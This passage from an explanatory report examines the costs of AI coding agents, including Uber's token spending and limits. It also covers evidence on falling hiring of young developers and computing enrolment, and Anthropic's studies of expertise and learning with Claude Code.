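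The formula leaves out later maintenance. In the original example, the agent saves $142 per change, but that saving disappears if the agent's code needs about 85 more minutes of a developer's time over its life than code written by hand. A developer could spend that long in one afternoon trying to understand a confusing refund function. The goal commands are too new for anyone to have years of maintenance records, and future agents might make maintenance cheaper.

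Comparing the cost with $300 also makes sense only for changes the team would otherwise have made by hand. If the animated map of orders costs $158 and is worth $50 to the shop, the shop loses $108, even though building it by hand would have cost more.

### What companies spent in 2026

Uber is the best-known example of how hard these costs are to predict. Huxiu's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026) reports that Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and used up its entire 2026 budget for AI tools within four months. About 95% of the engineers used AI coding tools every month, at $500 to $2,000 each.

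Huxiu's total of $24 million is a rough calculation that assumes 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month. Uber has not published the size of the budget. The overrun shows that Uber greatly underestimated how much its engineers would use the tools, but it doesn't show that the money was wasted. If an engineer's time is worth $100 an hour, even tools that cost $2,000 a month pay for themselves if they save 20 hours of useful work.

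*四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026) cites reports that Uber had encouraged that use with internal leaderboards. The company later limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, though employees could ask for more.

Leaderboards of this kind reward "tokenmaxxing", which means using as many tokens as possible and treating the total as a sign of productivity. Someone who solves a problem with one well-chosen prompt ranks below someone who leaves five agents rewriting the same file all night. The AI vendor also earns more from the second person, so neither the vendor nor the employee has much reason to stop. In August, Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the tokenmaxxing era was ending. *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the change to companies demanding a return on their token spending.

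Other companies had similar trouble. According to a June TechCrunch report relayed by Antipov, one firm received a $500 million bill for Claude after managers forgot to set limits. The firm is unnamed, so nobody can verify this. The report adds that token use grew sharply after better models came out in late 2025, even though the basic price per token had fallen.

It also cites Jellyfish data in which the heaviest AI users were twice as productive as others but used ten times as many resources. The heavier use could be worth the money. If a light user costs $200 a month in tokens and a heavy user costs $2,000, the company pays an extra $1,800 a month for as much additional output as another developer would produce. But this holds only if the heavier use caused the difference, and the most productive developers may simply use AI more. The extra output also has to be worth as much as the rest,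 and Cadillac tasks are a reason to doubt that.

*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that Uber's total AI spending has been stable since April. According to Uber, the cost per 1,000 requests to the same model has fallen by almost 34% from its peak, and the cost per session by 52%. Weekly requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August, mostly because seven times as many employees were using agents.

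The growth in requests starts in February but the stable spending starts in April, so these figures don't show that Uber got 9.4 times as much use for the same money. More than 70% of Uber's pull requests now come from agents, but the company doesn't report how much those changes are worth.

### Paying by the token

Developers on a flat monthly subscription pay nothing extra for an agent's retries until they reach the plan's limits. When vendors charge for usage, every retry and every extra file the agent reads adds to the bill. GitHub Copilot moved to token-based billing around the time Uber introduced its limits, and many developers objected.

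Uber splits its total spending into six factors:

$$\text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{turns}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{requests}}{\text{turn}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{request}} \times \frac{\text{price}}{\text{token}}$$

Turns, requests per turn and tokens per request multiply to set the bill, so cutting each by a fifth almost halves it. In an ordinary chat, the developer controls the number of turns by choosing whether to send another message. With a standing goal, the harness starts the turns, so the developer has to limit them in advance with a stop condition, a cap on attempts and a token budget. A vague stop condition can raise the bill as well as lower quality, because the agent may keep working long after the useful part is finished.

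Long conversations are particularly expensive because the model has to process the earlier text again with each request. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model has read about 10 million tokens after 100 steps and about 40 million after 200. Doubling the steps quadruples the cost, from about $80 to $320 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price for reading. Uber therefore limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even when the model could handle a million. Compaction and fresh sessions also save money by reducing the amount of earlier text the model has to process again.

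Vendors reduce the cost of rereading by storing recent text in a prompt cache for a limited time and charging less to reuse it. If a developer takes ten minutes to answer an agent's question and the cache lasts five, the next request processes the whole conversation at the higher price. Uber found that its engineers often paused for longer than five minutes, so it extended the cache to an hour. Slow replies can therefore raise the bill, which is one more reason to settle questions before a long run starts.

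Developers also have to choose a model for each task. Uber sends smaller tasks to cheaper models and shows engineers the running cost of a session in the terminal. But monitoring spending takes time. At $100 an hour, a developer who spends 12 minutes finding a way to save $10 in tokens costs the company a net $10. For small jobs, setting good defaults once for the whole team makes more sense. Uber also has a dashboard that automatically flags common kinds of waste.

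Under a limit like Uber's $1,500, a developer could pay for three overnight runs at $400 each and have $300 left for the rest of the month. The limit applies equally to a run that replaces the shop's pricing code and one that builds an animated map, so the developer has to decide for each large job whether the goal is worth an overnight run.

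## Demand for developers and the skills they need

If a change to the online shop costs $158 instead of $300, the owner can get the same changes with fewer developers, or ask for more changes. Agents reduce the labour each piece of software needs, which lowers demand for developers. They also make software cheaper, so people want more of it, which raises demand for developers. Whether the number of jobs rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

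### When cheaper software means more jobs

Suppose a company's 100 developers build 100 features a year, and agents halve the labour per feature. The company then needs 50 developers if customers still want 100 features, 75 if they want 150, and 150 if they want 300. It needs all 100 of its current developers only if customers want at least 200 features.

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$. If labour per feature changes by a factor $m$ and the price by a factor $p$, employment changes by a factor

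$$E = m \times p^{-\varepsilon}.$$

When the price falls as much as the labour does, $p = m$ and employment grows only if the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is above 1. If the price halves, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.58 when output rises by half and about 1.58 when output triples.

The price usually falls by less than the labour, because the company also has to pay for tokens. In the earlier cost example, a change took three hours by hand. With the agent, each accepted change takes 1.25 hours of a developer's time, counting rejected attempts. Labour falls by 58%, but the cost falls by only 47%. The shop would need to order 2.4 times as many changes to keep the developers equally busy, which requires an elasticity of about 1.37. If the company keeps some of the savings as profit instead of cutting its prices, demand has to respond even more strongly.

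Lower prices also raise demand more for some kinds of software than for others. A shop needs only one checkout system, however cheap such systems become. But a dentist who keeps appointments on paper because a custom program would cost $50,000 might well order one for $10,000. Early job losses don't rule out later job growth, because a company can stop hiring this month, while the dentist may take years to find out that the program has become affordable.

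### Young developers in the payroll data

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) update a study they first released in August 2025. They follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026, and sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Software development is in the most exposed group.

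Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

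The July 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which uses the same payroll source, shows that employment had dropped sharply among software developers aged 22 to 25 and modestly in the next-youngest groups, but had grown among older developers. According to a newsletter by Sivan, the 2025 version of the study reported a 20% fall for the youngest developers between October 2022 and July 2025.

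Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations weakened mainly because companies hired fewer of them. Departures fell, and by at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Young developers therefore had more trouble finding a job but were not especially likely to lose one they already had.

A hiring slowdown can quickly reduce a company's share of young workers, even without dismissals. ABC 17 News carried an analysis of more than 120,000 employees at large public technology companies, in which the share aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0% in January 2023 to 6.8% in July 2025. If those workers' ages were evenly spread, half of them would have turned 26 in that time. The share would then have fallen to about 7.5% if nobody left and the companies hired no one that young.

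Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries followed similar trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI. The trend was slightly different for young software developers, whose pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay after 2022, though the gap later narrowed. Their average pay could have risen without anyone getting a raise. If a company used to hire one junior at $80,000 and another at $120,000, and now hires only the second, its average junior salary rises from $100,000 to $120,000. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's pay.

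### Interest rates, over-hiring and other suspects

AI is only one possible cause of the slowdown. The table shows how well four others explain it. It uses a slightly different measure, which compares employment among the youngest workers in the most and least exposed jobs. On that measure, the most exposed jobs fell behind by 18 percentage points.

| Explanation | How it could produce the gap | What the payroll data suggest |
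|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Companies can't borrow cheaply to expand, so they stop hiring | The gap stays at 18 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates |
| Hiring too many people in the pandemic | Companies shrink back to their normal size | Exposed jobs had returned to their earlier relative position by late 2022, but the gap kept growing |
| Remote work | Companies find it harder to train beginners at a distance | The gap shrinks to 15 points |
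| Disrupted education | Recent graduates learned less during the pandemic | The gap shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation |

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, but the result is ambiguous. Language models are good at textbook knowledge, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. The interest-rate test may miss how much higher rates hurt software companies, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

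Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated the analysis without computer occupations and found almost the same gap, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain the whole pattern. But because this analysis leaves out developers, it can't show why their jobs disappeared. Over-hiring may still account for much of their decline, as may a 2022 tax change that stopped US companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development.

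According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the declines before 2024 were probably due mostly to causes other than AI. Standing goals can't have affected any of these figures much, since the commands arrived only weeks before the data end.

National surveys show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which was compatible with no gap. A summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Few developers work in those fields, so the discrepancy is less of a problem for conclusions about them.

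Companies appear to be hiring far fewer young developers, and AI has probably contributed since 2024. The data can't show how much of the decline AI caused.

### Missing office jobs and shrinking computing courses

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers believe the cause is companies not hiring people rather than laying them off, and the payroll data match this explanation.

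The number of "missing" jobs is the difference between the actual job count and an extended trend line, so it depends on the trend. If white-collar employment without AI would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than the trend since 2019, no jobs would be missing. The researchers themselves mention interest rates and pandemic over-hiring as possible causes of the gap. The figure also covers office workers in general, so it can't be used to tell how many of the missing jobs are for developers.

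According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation. Because RAISE US exists to help workers adapt to AI, it has some reason to emphasise the problem, although its AI-company partners might prefer a less alarming figure.

The report's vacancy data show that, in industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. If that average were 20%, the share would now be between 18.4% and 19.4%, a modest drop. Advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they are less serious about filling.

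Computing enrolment is falling faster than the number of entry-level job advertisements. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell this fall by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. Graduate enrolment in computing fell by 10.4%. Final figures are due in January.

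A 12.4% fall in total enrollment can mean a much larger fall among new students. Suppose a degree has 100 students, 25 in each year. If the final-year students graduate and nobody else leaves, a new total of about 88 means only 13 students joined, roughly half as many as graduated. A similar drop seems to have happened at Carleton College in Minnesota, which has 73 final-year computer-science majors and 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch (2026).

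The fall follows a long boom. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, undergraduate computer-science enrolment rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 in 2025, still nearly twice the 2015 figure. Students may be avoiding computing because they expect AI to do the work, or because they have heard that graduates can't find jobs, whether or not AI is the cause. Enrolment figures don't show which reason applies, and they measure the future supply of developers, not the demand for them. If demand recovers by 2030, too few people may have studied computing to meet it.

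### What 400,000 Claude Code sessions suggest about skill

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines what people contribute when they work with an agent. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and judged who had made them.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about eight when the user kept control of the execution.

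Claude also rated how much each person seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. A session counted as a "verified success" if the person appeared to have achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes. The success rates in the table are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software.

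| Measure | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions per prompt | 5 | 12 for experts |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 for experts |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate upwards |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate upwards |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% for everyone else |

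Most of the benefit came from reaching the intermediate level, which suggests that beginners can use an agent fairly well long before they become experts.

A person's occupation made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time. For at least partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, but they may have been more likely to tell Claude when they were satisfied, which counted as evidence of success.

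Anthropic concludes that subject expertise matters more than coding skill. The results only partly support this, because Anthropic never measured coding skill separately. It rated what people knew about the task at hand, and for many tasks that knowledge is about code. If the task is to make a database faster, for example, the subject expert is a developer. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

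The ratings may also exaggerate the value of expertise. Claude judged people partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so a session that went badly could make someone look less expert. People outside software may have chosen tasks that were easier in ways the adjustments miss. The study also could not observe later failures, such as a lawyer's script that passes its tests today but fails next year.

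The study is also weak evidence about standing goals, because it covered only interactive sessions and its data end before Claude Code got its goal command. Writing a goal is mostly planning, so it probably draws on the same knowledge, but someone who has left for the night can't correct the agent when it runs into trouble.

### Learning to judge code without writing it

Experienced developers learned to spot bad code largely by writing it and dealing with the problems it caused. A developer who once spent a weekend repairing wrong refunds is likely to ask about refunds before the next pricing project. If agents write the code and fix the faults, beginners may never develop that judgment.

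The payroll study offers tentative evidence of this problem. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that rely on book knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. The first pattern was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education. But if both hold, AI is reducing demand for what beginners already know, while the jobs where they would learn the rest are getting scarcer.

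In the Claude Code data, for example, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. This is good for people who want working software, but it gives beginners fewer chances to learn how programs fail.

In a randomised trial published by Anthropic in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those who coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The engineers with the assistant finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Some of them used the assistant to explain things and scored well, while those who left most of the work to it scored poorly. The engineers chose how to use the assistant,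 so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

Balepur and colleagues found a similar loss of understanding among students who used an agent. But both experiments tested people on the same day, after a short exercise, so neither can rule out that beginners might eventually learn more by working with agents. A beginner who does so for a year may see many more programs, designs and failures than one who types every line. A study could test this by following two groups of new developers for a year or more and then measuring how well they find faults in unfamiliar code.

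In the meantime, teams can set up practice for junior developers. A senior developer could plant bugs in an agent's pull request, as in the tests of verifiers described earlier, and ask a junior to find them. Juniors could also draft a goal's stop condition and then look for faulty work that met it. Nobody has shown that these exercises replace years of programming, but they at least train the skills that supervision requires.

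### What employers have done about junior roles

Employers have responded partly by asking beginners for more experience. NPower (2026), a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs, reports that employers want two to three years from people at the start of their careers. Related research by the Burning Glass Institute (2026), which drew on job advertisements for 52 technology roles and discussions among employers, found that AI is automating the well-defined tasks juniors used to learn from.

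The consulting firm PwC also found rising requirements. Its US chief AI officer, Dan Priest, told Fortune (2026) that "employers are changing what they ask for in entry-level roles". He denied that they are using AI as a pretext, but said employers, schools and governments need to help people build these abilities earlier.

A company has little reason to solve the problem alone. Suppose a junior costs $30,000 more than they produce in the first year and produces $20,000 more than they cost in each later year. The company loses money if the junior leaves before the middle of the third year. A rival can wait and then offer a slightly higher salary to someone who is already trained, but if every company does this, no juniors get trained.

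The shortage would also take years to become obvious. For example, a profession of 300,000 people whose careers last 30 years needs 10,000 newcomers a year. If it halves its intake for five years, it ends up 25,000 people short, or about 8%. Employers might hardly notice, especially if agents do some of the work. But ten years later, half of the people who should have been moving into senior positions would be missing. Hiring more beginners then wouldn't help quickly, because they would need ten years to gain the same experience.

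If agents learn to do senior developers' work within those ten years, the shortage won't matter. A company that stops hiring juniors is in effect betting that agents will.

### Who will direct the agents

Many people predict that developers will become managers of agents. Schieferdecker expects their work to shift from producing code to defining what a system should do, designing its architecture, setting quality goals and verifying the result. In Anthropic's data, people do most of the planning and Claude does most of the execution, which suggests that much of this shift has already happened for people who use Claude Code. The data don't show how many of these managers companies will need. If one developer can direct three agents, a company might employ fewer developers or take on more projects, depending on the demand for software.

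Others expect fewer and more senior developers. The payroll data clearly show a shift toward senior developers, but they don't yet show a decline in jobs for experienced people, because employment of older developers has been growing. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that startups built around AI have smaller, more senior and more technical teams. Their own sample contains few very small firms, so the payroll data could miss both the jobs that startups create and the jobs they do without.

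Subject experts may also make more of their own software. In one of Anthropic's examples, a lawyer builds a script that looks for missing clauses in a folder of contracts. This doesn't necessarily take work from a developer, since few law firms would have hired one for such a small job. It might create work later, if the whole firm starts to depend on the script and somebody has to secure and maintain it. But if the lawyer can also direct an agent to do the maintenance, a growing amount of software will need no professional developer, so even a large rise in demand for software wouldn't guarantee more jobs for developers.

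Finally, supervision may also become automated. Claude already makes about 30% of the planning decisions in a typical session, and other models approve commands, review pull requests and decide when a goal is met. Anthropic suggests watching whether expertise starts to matter less, which would suggest that models are supplying the judgment that people now bring. In that case, training more supervisors would be the wrong response to the shortage of junior jobs.

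Some decisions would still belong to people, because they depend on what somebody wants. An agent can point out that nobody has said how long customers have to return an item, but the shop's owner has to choose between 14 days and 30. The owner can do that without knowing how to program. If such choices are all that remains of supervision, many of the people directing agents won't be developers.
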